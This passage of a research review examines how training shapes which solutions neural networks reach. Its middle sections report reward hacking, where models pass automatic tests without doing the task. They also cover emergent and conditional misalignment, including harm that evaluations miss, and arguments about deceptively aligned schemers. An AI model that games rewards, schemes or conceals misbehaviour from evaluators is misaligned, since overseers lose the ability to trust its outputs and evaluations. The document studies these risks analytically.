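Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. For example, suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5 per cent of the time, and training raises this to 90 per cent on eight of them and lowers it to zero on the other two. The single-attempt score rises from 5 to 72 per cent, but the score for 100 attempts falls from 99.4 to 80 per cent. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made existing solutions more likely and narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

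Two replies dispute this. Wen and colleagues (2025) objected that a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. A guess that works on average once in a thousand attempts has a 64 per cent chance of working at least once in 1,024. When they also required correct reasoning, the trained model kept its lead at large $k$. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions, so luck does not explain all the correct answers. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks, with a penalty that kept it from drifting too far too fast. It solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. The narrowing may therefore depend on the length and variety of training, and reinforcement learning need not always cause it.

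Reinforcement learning can also make each model's outputs more uniform while making models of different sizes less alike. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematics data, with some solutions written as code and others in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning then quickly made one format dominate, usually the one that worked best for that model. Smaller models tended to settle on code and larger ones on ordinary language, even when they were pretrained on the same mixture.

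### Reward hacking at several developers

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs. Several developers have seen this in their models. The models seem to have converged on a strategy, but the causes are hard to separate.

Many of the developers train with the same objective, rewarding code for passing automatic tests. If a test suite accepts a shortcut that is easier than the real solution, any effective search may find it, as the data account would predict. Most developers also use similar forms of reinforcement learning, and many use similar test environments with similar weaknesses. Their training data includes public discussions of how to cheat on tests, and a model trained on another model's outputs could inherit the habit. Any of these factors could explain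 why several developers have met the problem. Their experience shows that the behaviour is easy to produce under current practice, but it is little evidence of what would happen under a different practice.

### Narrow lessons that spread

Fine-tuning experiments offer more control, because researchers can choose what a model is trained on and see what else changes. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained aligned language models on code with security flaws, and the models began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This spread from narrow training to broad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was absent after training on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with new narrow datasets, and note that experts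 surveyed beforehand had not expected it.

It is a puzzle about inductive bias. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine only, or about everything. Both solutions fit the training data. In a later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues showed that the narrow solution exists. To reach it, they added a penalty whenever the model's answers outside medicine moved away from those of the original model. They then compared the two solutions in two ways:

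- *Efficiency* is how low the training loss gets for a given size of change to the model.
- *Stability* is how little the loss rises when random noise disturbs that change.

The broad solution did better on both.

The two-weight linear model illustrates these measures. A medical question is the input (1, 2), where the 1 marks the subject and the 2 marks any request for advice. Any other question is (0, 2). The output measures how bad the advice is, and the training target is 5 on medical questions. A narrow solution must output 0 on (0, 2), so its weights are (5, 0). Gradient descent from (0, 0) instead reaches the broad solution (1, 2), which outputs 4 on every other question. The broad solution's weight vector has length 2.24 and fits the training data perfectly. A narrow solution of that length outputs only 2.24 on medical questions and has a loss of 3.8. If we add noise to the weights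 of each perfect fit in proportion to their length, the loss rises five times as much for the narrow one.

In this model, both advantages arise because the broad change is shorter, so they are not independent evidence. They also fit more than one account. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, and an optimiser that stays near its start will favour the smaller change. A solution that tolerates noise also occupies a larger region of weight space, as the volume account requires. The broad change is shorter only because the shared feature is larger than the medical one. In a real model, pretraining determines the relative sizes of such features, so the result also depends on the pretraining data.

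Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a narrower solution by changing only the learning-rate schedule. They trained a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score. In these pairs, the better-aligned run scored at most about 2 points higher out of 100 on 320 questions about harmful topics. As with the recurrent networks of Qian and Pehlevan, an alternative solution existed, but ordinary training did not find it. All the runs used the same model and dataset, so they are a small sample of possible training recipes.

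Fine-tuning affects the answers to some prompts more than others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the training prompts inside the model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model gave more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Similarly, in the linear model, the answer to a new question changes in proportion to the question's overlap with the training question. The correlation probably overstates the relationship, because the team averaged prompts in groups and reported the result from the best layer. Rewriting the same lessons in another format, for example as code instead of advice, cut the misalignment by about half.

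### One shared kind of misalignment?

Training on different narrow datasets often has similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that one model, trained separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, gave misaligned answers in 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of cases respectively. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues proposed that such models share an internal direction, a pattern of activity that researchers can add to induce misalignment or remove to reduce it.

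Li and colleagues found that whether the direction is shared depends on the format of the data. In one model, the cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. The three advice datasets therefore make the direction look more universal than it is.

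Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for shared structure in a model before fine-tuning. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter model read identical answers, first as the words of a reckless speaker and then as those of a cautious one, and recorded the difference in its activity. The differences in four subjects, including code, overlapped about 650 times as much as random directions would. Blocking this shared part during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random part of the same size changed nothing. The block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the experiment did not isolate what makes that behaviour generalise.

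On this evidence, fine-tuning uses a distinction the model already makes between kinds of speaker. That would explain why separate fine-tunes of one model end up alike, since they inherit the distinction from the same pretrained weights. This is a form of the common-source account. A study of one model cannot show whether models from different developers learn the same distinction. Nadaf's experiments also failed to reproduce the original control result, because his models trained on educational code gave at least as many misaligned answers as those trained on insecure code.

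Some of the damage may come from losing earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public forum, and even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted caused more. The content of the training data mattered more clearly in reward models, which score answers to train other models. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) used 1,000 pairs of answers in which the harmful one was labeled as better. Training on pairs from one subject reversed a reward model's preferences in seven others. Any narrow training brought the model's representations of good and harmful answers closer together, but only the harmful data reversed their order.

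A test can also make a model's bad behaviour look narrower than it is. Developers sometimes add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model does not learn to show it unprompted. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, trained this way on its own outputs, gave no misaligned answers under ordinary instructions, but 11.6 per cent of its answers were misaligned when it was given the training instruction again. Two models can therefore behave the same on every question in an evaluation and still differ under a condition that the evaluators did not try.

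### Simplicity and the goals that training produces

Arguments about deceptive alignment concern a difference of this kind. A deceptively aligned model, also called a schemer, has a goal its developers did not intend and behaves well in training because it expects this to help it pursue that goal later. During training it acts like an aligned model, so the training data cannot rule it out. Some researchers have therefore tried to use inductive bias to predict whether training would produce a schemer or an aligned model.

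*How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) compares three kinds of model that would do equally well in training. One contains the intended goal directly. Another contains a pointer to the goal, an instruction to do whatever people want according to its knowledge of the world. The deceptive model has some other long-term goal and works out that behaving well in training will serve that goal. Almost any long-term goal would give it this reason to behave well, so its goal can be very simple and many different goals would work. Hubinger argues that a preference for simplicity could therefore favour deception, but notes that a deceptive model also has to use computation on its plan, which counts against it.

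We can make the simplicity argument exact by giving each model a weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$, where the length is that of its description in bits. Suppose the models share everything except their goals and the machinery for deception. Let the intended goal, or the pointer to it, take $a$ bits, let the machinery for deception take $r$ bits, and let another goal $g$ take $\ell(g)$ bits. Then

$$\text{aligned}=2^{-a},\qquad \text{deceptive}=2^{-r}\sum_g 2^{-\ell(g)}\le 2^{-r}.$$

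The sum cannot exceed 1, because in any code that lets a reader tell where each description ends, using a short description leaves fewer available for everything else. However many goals would lead to deception, the deceptive models together outweigh the aligned one by a factor of at most $2^{a-r}$. If the pointer takes 20 bits and the machinery 10, that factor is about a thousand. If the machinery takes 30 bits instead, the aligned model outweighs the deceptive ones by at least about a thousand to one. The argument therefore depends on the lengths of the pointer and the machinery, which nobody has measured.

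Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, doubted that simplicity would make much difference, because a model that already knows a great deal needs few extra bits to single out any one concept. This is a good reason to expect a short pointer, but under the weighting above, even 20 bits is a factor of a million. A small difference in length is therefore negligible only if the real bias towards simplicity is much weaker than that weighting assumes. Mingard and colleagues found that the strength of this bias varied with the starting weights, but they measured it for functions of seven binary inputs, and such functions have no goals.

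The fine-tuning results suggest that the relevant kind of simplicity depends on what a model has already learned. Pretraining had made bad advice on every subject easier to learn than bad advice on only one. Pretraining might also make it easy to adopt the goal of doing whatever the user wants, or the role of a familiar character who deceives. The length of a goal in an abstract code is a poor guide to how easily a model would learn either.

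Carlsmith gave more weight to a counting argument. On this argument, we should take scheming seriously unless we find a reason against it, because a schemer could have many different goals and an aligned model only a few. He called this version "hazy" because it does not specify how likely training is to produce each kind of model. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent under ordinary training methods.

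Belrose and Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. In Mingard's seven-input task, for instance, almost all the functions that fit the training data do badly on new inputs, yet networks trained on simple targets did well. Counting functions as if they were equally likely is a mistake because far more weight settings produce some functions than others.

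Hubinger answered that the count should cover programs or weight settings, not functions. This keeps the argument's structure but leaves it without evidence. Many goals are clearly compatible with scheming, but nobody knows how much of weight space schemers occupy. Belrose and Pope's objection removes one reason to expect scheming but does not show that scheming is unlikely. They also deny that a network must contain a goal as a separate part that we could swap for another. If they are right, the lengths $a$ and $\ell(g)$ may not correspond to anything in a real network.

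Hubinger also considered the case where path dependence is high. In this scenario, a model first acquires rough substitutes for the intended goal and later learns that it is in training. Gradient descent then makes its goals more long-term, because a model with long-term goals has a reason to perform well. After that, its performance no longer depends on what its goals are, so training stops correcting them and they "crystallise".

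The last step is doubtful as a general claim about training. Weight decay and the noise of small batches can keep changing features of the weights that no longer affect the loss, as in the two-weight network of Das and colleagues. A goal with no effect on the loss could therefore fade or drift, though not necessarily towards the intended goal. Such changes would also weaken a schemer's motive for behaving well in training, since good behaviour protects its goal only if training then leaves that goal unchanged. Carlsmith treats this protection as a separate condition for scheming.

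Scherlis and Belrose came closest to measuring volume when they found a smaller local volume for their poisoned image classifier. This is weak evidence that hidden bad behaviour takes a longer description. But a schemer might need far fewer bits than that classifier, because it would derive its behaviour from a goal instead of storing particular wrong answers.

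## Test designs that separate the explanations

Released models differ in data, architecture, optimiser and developer all at once, so comparing them can show that they are alike but rarely why. To find the cause, researchers have to train networks themselves and control what differs between them.

### What each account predicts

If networks trained with one recipe reliably reach the same solution, researchers can test why by training a second group with one factor changed. They then check whether the second group matches the first on inputs whose answers the training data do not settle. The table gives each account's prediction, assuming no other account contributes. A dagger marks a prediction that at least one other account shares.

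| Factor changed | Optimiser account | Volume account | Data account | Common-source account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Differ | Match † | Match † | Match † |
| Starting distribution | Differ † | Differ † | Match † | Match † |
| Architecture | Differ † | Differ † | Match † | Match † |
| Data structure | Differ † | Differ † | Differ † | Match |
| Overlap in training sources | Match † | Match † | Match † | Differ |

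Changing the data structure here means removing a regularity from the documents while leaving most of each one intact. Changing the overlap means training the second group on different documents of the same kind, with no text written by other models. The common-source account also covers copied training recipes, but a recipe can affect a network only through its parts, such as the optimiser and architecture, which have their own rows.

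Isolating the volume account or the data account takes a combination of changes. If networks still reach the same solution when the optimiser changes but not when the architecture changes, only the volume account fits. If they still reach it after both of those changes but not after a regularity is removed from the data, only the data account fits.

Changing only the data does not fully separate the explanations, because which fit gradient descent reaches also depends on the data. In the two-weight model with target 5, replacing the training input (1, 2) with (2, 1) moves the final weights from (1, 2) to (2, 1). New data can also change which functions fit, and therefore which fitting function is most common. Experiments with altered text therefore show that the data matter, but not that they are the only cause.

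Researchers can separate the optimiser and volume accounts by choosing a new starting distribution for which the two make different predictions. Multiplying all the starting weights of a ReLU classifier without bias terms by a positive constant does not change its predicted labels, so the volume account predicts a match, while the optimiser account predicts a difference because the scale affects gradient descent. The experiments on ResNet-9's starting scale came close to this test, since batch normalisation also makes the predicted labels largely insensitive to the scale of the weights.

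A team could vary the overlap in sources by dividing a collection of documents into halves, training one model on each half, and comparing that pair with two models trained on the same half. They would first have to remove near-duplicates, because copies of one article could land in both halves. Fu and colleagues trained their language models on the same 10 billion tokens, so comparing those models cannot test the effect of overlap.

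### Changing optimiser and data together

If several accounts are partly true, changing one factor at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a team trains networks with two optimisers on two versions of the data, with 20 runs for each combination. The table gives invented numbers of runs that reach some strategy S:

| | Regularity present | Regularity removed |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 19 | 18 |
| Adam | 19 | 6 |

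A team that started from SGD with the regularity present and changed one factor at a time would never see the bottom right cell. Switching to Adam would leave the count at 19, and removing the regularity would lower it to 18, so neither factor would seem to matter. If the two effects simply added up, making both changes would also give 18. The actual count is 6, and the difference between the two optimiser effects is

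$$(6-18)-(19-19)=-12.$$

This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. The interaction is 60 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14. Either the regularity or SGD is enough to produce S in most runs, but when both are absent, most runs miss S.

The table still doesn't show whether SGD steers networks towards S or Adam steers them away from it. On a small enough task, the team could add a row for guess and check. If 18 of 20 randomly sampled networks used S after the regularity was removed, S would be common among networks that fit the training data, and Adam would be steering networks away from it. If only 6 did, SGD would be steering networks towards S.

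Fu and colleagues found that the effect of the optimiser depended on the architecture. Muon gave higher remainder scores than AdamW at period 10 in two architectures but not in Mamba-2, so a team that had tested only Mamba-2 would have drawn the opposite conclusion about Muon. Muon also only partly replaced AdamW in the Muon runs, because AdamW still updated the number embeddings, which are the part the probes read.

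Their addition experiments crossed optimiser with task, and the results resemble the invented table, since the choice of optimiser mattered only for single-token sums. But each combination had only two seeds, and the tasks also differed in how often examples were repeated. There are only about 500,000 single-token sums, and each one appeared roughly 1,000 times in training, while the longer sums came from a far larger pool.

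### What repeated runs can establish

Suppose a recipe leads to strategies other than the usual one with a combined probability $p$. The chance that $n$ independent runs all miss them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ when all $n$ runs agree:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs, all reaching one strategy | Upper bound on all other strategies combined |
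|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If the true probability were above 14 per cent, fewer than one in twenty such studies would get 20 agreeing runs. For more than about 30 runs, $3/n$ approximates this bound well. Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a small trial has a side effect, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that works at any confidence level. At 99 per cent confidence, the bound for 20 runs rises to 21 per cent.

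The 7 per cent bound for Qian and Pehlevan's 40 matching recurrent networks applies only to the average over their four starting scales. For any one scale, with ten seeds, the bound is 26 per cent.

These figures hold only if the comparison always detects a different strategy. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If a comparison of networks detected a different strategy only half the time, the bound for 20 runs would double to 28 per cent.

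The runs must also be independent in the part of training under study. Twenty fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model sample fine-tuning 20 times but pretraining only once. If pretraining sometimes produces a model that fine-tunes differently, more fine-tuning runs from the same weights won't reveal it.

### Why interventions are needed as well

Training with more seeds tightens the bound for only one training recipe, and it is a slow way to find rare strategies. It would take about three million runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a strategy that appears in one run in a million. Adding a penalty for resembling the usual solution, as Qian and Pehlevan did, can produce an alternative in far fewer runs, though it doesn't show how often ordinary training would reach that alternative.

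Once researchers have an alternative solution, they can remove the penalty and resume ordinary training from there. The alternative must fit the task as well as the usual solution does, since otherwise training might leave it just to lower the loss. If training then returns to the usual solution, the optimiser favours that solution over an equally good one. If training stays at the alternative, the alternative may be rare because it fills little of weight space or because ordinary starting points do not lead to it. Estimates of local volume could help distinguish these two explanations.

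Researchers can also test whether timing matters by applying a penalty only at the start of training, then removing it and continuing until the loss matches that of an ordinary run. If the two solutions still differ, that would show that early training affects the final solution. If the difference fades during later training, a brief early change is unlikely to explain why two laboratories' models differ.

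### Estimating implicit regularisation from gradients

Crossed experiments can show that an optimiser matters without showing what it prefers. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* offers a way to estimate the preference. The method looks for an explicit penalty $R$ that would have had the same effect as the training procedure. If the trained weights $\hat\theta$ minimise the loss plus this penalty, the two gradients must cancel:

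$$\nabla L(\hat\theta)+\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0.$$

The researcher chooses a family of penalties and adjusts the penalty's strength until its gradient cancels the loss gradient as nearly as possible at the trained weights. Suppose a model has one weight and the loss $\tfrac12(w-5)^2$, and training ends at $w=4$. The slope of the loss there is −1. A penalty $\lambda w^2$ has slope $8\lambda$ at that point, so the slopes cancel when $8\lambda=1$, which gives the estimate $\lambda=0.125$. Minimising the loss plus this penalty gives $w=4$. A network with many weights gives one such equation per weight.

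A second version of the method works during training. It compares each weight update with the update the loss alone would have produced, then fits a penalty to the differences.

The team tested the method on small ReLU networks trained with known penalties on the absolute and squared sizes of the weights. It recovered the strengths of both penalties accurately when they were moderate. It was less accurate for very weak penalties, which left too little signal, and for very strong ones, which pushed many weights close to zero, where the two penalties had nearly the same gradient. The second version of the method also recovered the penalty on steep slopes that theory predicts for training steps of finite size.

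Another test used linear regression with ten weights, where stopping early has the same effect as a known quadratic penalty with 55 separate coefficients. One trained model gives only ten equations, too few to determine all 55. The method recovered the full penalty from models trained on many datasets. When it used one model and a penalty simplified to ten coefficients, the estimate didn't match the theory, but retraining to completion with this wrong penalty gave exactly the same weights as stopping early.

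A penalty can therefore reproduce a result without being its cause. In the one-weight example, the penalty $|w|$ also gives $w=4$. The two penalties give different results only on new data. If the target changes from 5 to 10, the squared penalty gives 8 and the absolute one gives 9. Unfinished training could also explain the result, since gradient descent without a penalty, starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, passes $w=4$ after about 15 steps and then continues towards 5. Estimates from several datasets and several points in training can help rule out these alternatives.

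In a harder test, the team used dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training. They estimated an equivalent penalty on squared weights for ten MNIST networks, then retrained each from the same starting weights with that penalty in place of dropout. Median test accuracy was 98.35 per cent with dropout, 97.85 with the fitted penalty, and 97.86 with neither. All the networks classified every training image correctly, but the retrained networks disagreed with the originals on a median of 1.7 per cent of test images. The poor fit had already suggested that the penalty might not reproduce dropout's effect, but even a good fit would have needed checking by retraining.

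More fundamentally, the method detects only departures from the loss gradient. In the two-weight model, gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2) because it follows the gradient exactly. The loss gradient is zero at (1, 2), as it is at every perfect fit, so the version that uses only the final weights detects no penalty. The version that uses updates also detects none if the steps are very small. The optimiser may therefore be biased towards some perfect fits even when the estimate is near zero.

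### Controls

Optimisers often reach different training losses, and a solution can keep changing as the loss falls, so a comparison at the end of training can mix the effect of the optimiser with the effect of fitting the training data more closely. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, compared SGD with a quasi-Newton method, which uses the curvature of the loss to choose its steps. When trained for long enough, the quasi-Newton networks reached a lower loss than the SGD networks but did worse on test data. Some differences remained when both methods were stopped early enough to do adequately on test data. In particular, the barriers between solutions, where the loss rises, were still lower for SGD.

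Other comparisons also fail to separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the loss. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Adam and two versions of Muon reached different losses on the same picture, and lower loss came with better representations. The paper presents this as evidence that better minima produce better representations, but the optimiser and the loss changed together. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on three scrambled versions of MNIST in turn. Shampoo, an optimiser that takes some account of how weights interact, produced representations with fewer effective dimensions than SGD or AdamW did from the same starting weights. The team used test error to decide when to stop training, so the training losses may have differed. They describe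 their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a methodological contribution.

Researchers could deal with this by saving networks at several levels of loss and comparing them at each level. They would still have to compare the networks, because networks with the same loss may behave differently. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) found that a lower training loss did not necessarily mean higher test accuracy. Equal loss can also be misleading when the networks are trained on different data. For example, a model trained on text with random numbers will have a higher loss however well it learns, because nobody can predict those numbers. Researchers could instead match networks by their loss on the unaltered words.

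Similarity scores also need to be compared with those from untrained networks and shuffled inputs, the baselines that researchers use for pretrained models. Simple methods are also useful baselines. Fu and colleagues applied PPMI, which relies on counts of words that occur near each other, to the same text as their language models. PPMI scored 27 on remainders at period 10, while the transformer scored 85, so a score of 27 on that test would not be evidence of anything specific to neural networks.

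The test must include new inputs on which the candidate solutions give different outputs. If (1, 2) is the only training input, the weights (1, 2) and (0, 2.5) both output 10 on the new input (2, 4), but they output 1 and 0 on (1, 0). Researchers should therefore work out beforehand which inputs would distinguish the strategies they have in mind, and include a broad range of other inputs in case a network has found a strategy nobody considered.

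Researchers also need to define "the same solution" before they look at the results, including the level of comparison, the score, the threshold and the inputs. For modular addition, 20 networks might all use waves, while no two use the same set of frequencies. The 14 per cent bound would then apply only if using waves is enough to count as the same solution. Researchers should also run the comparison on two networks deliberately trained to use different strategies, because a test that cannot distinguish those would show agreement for any set of seeds.
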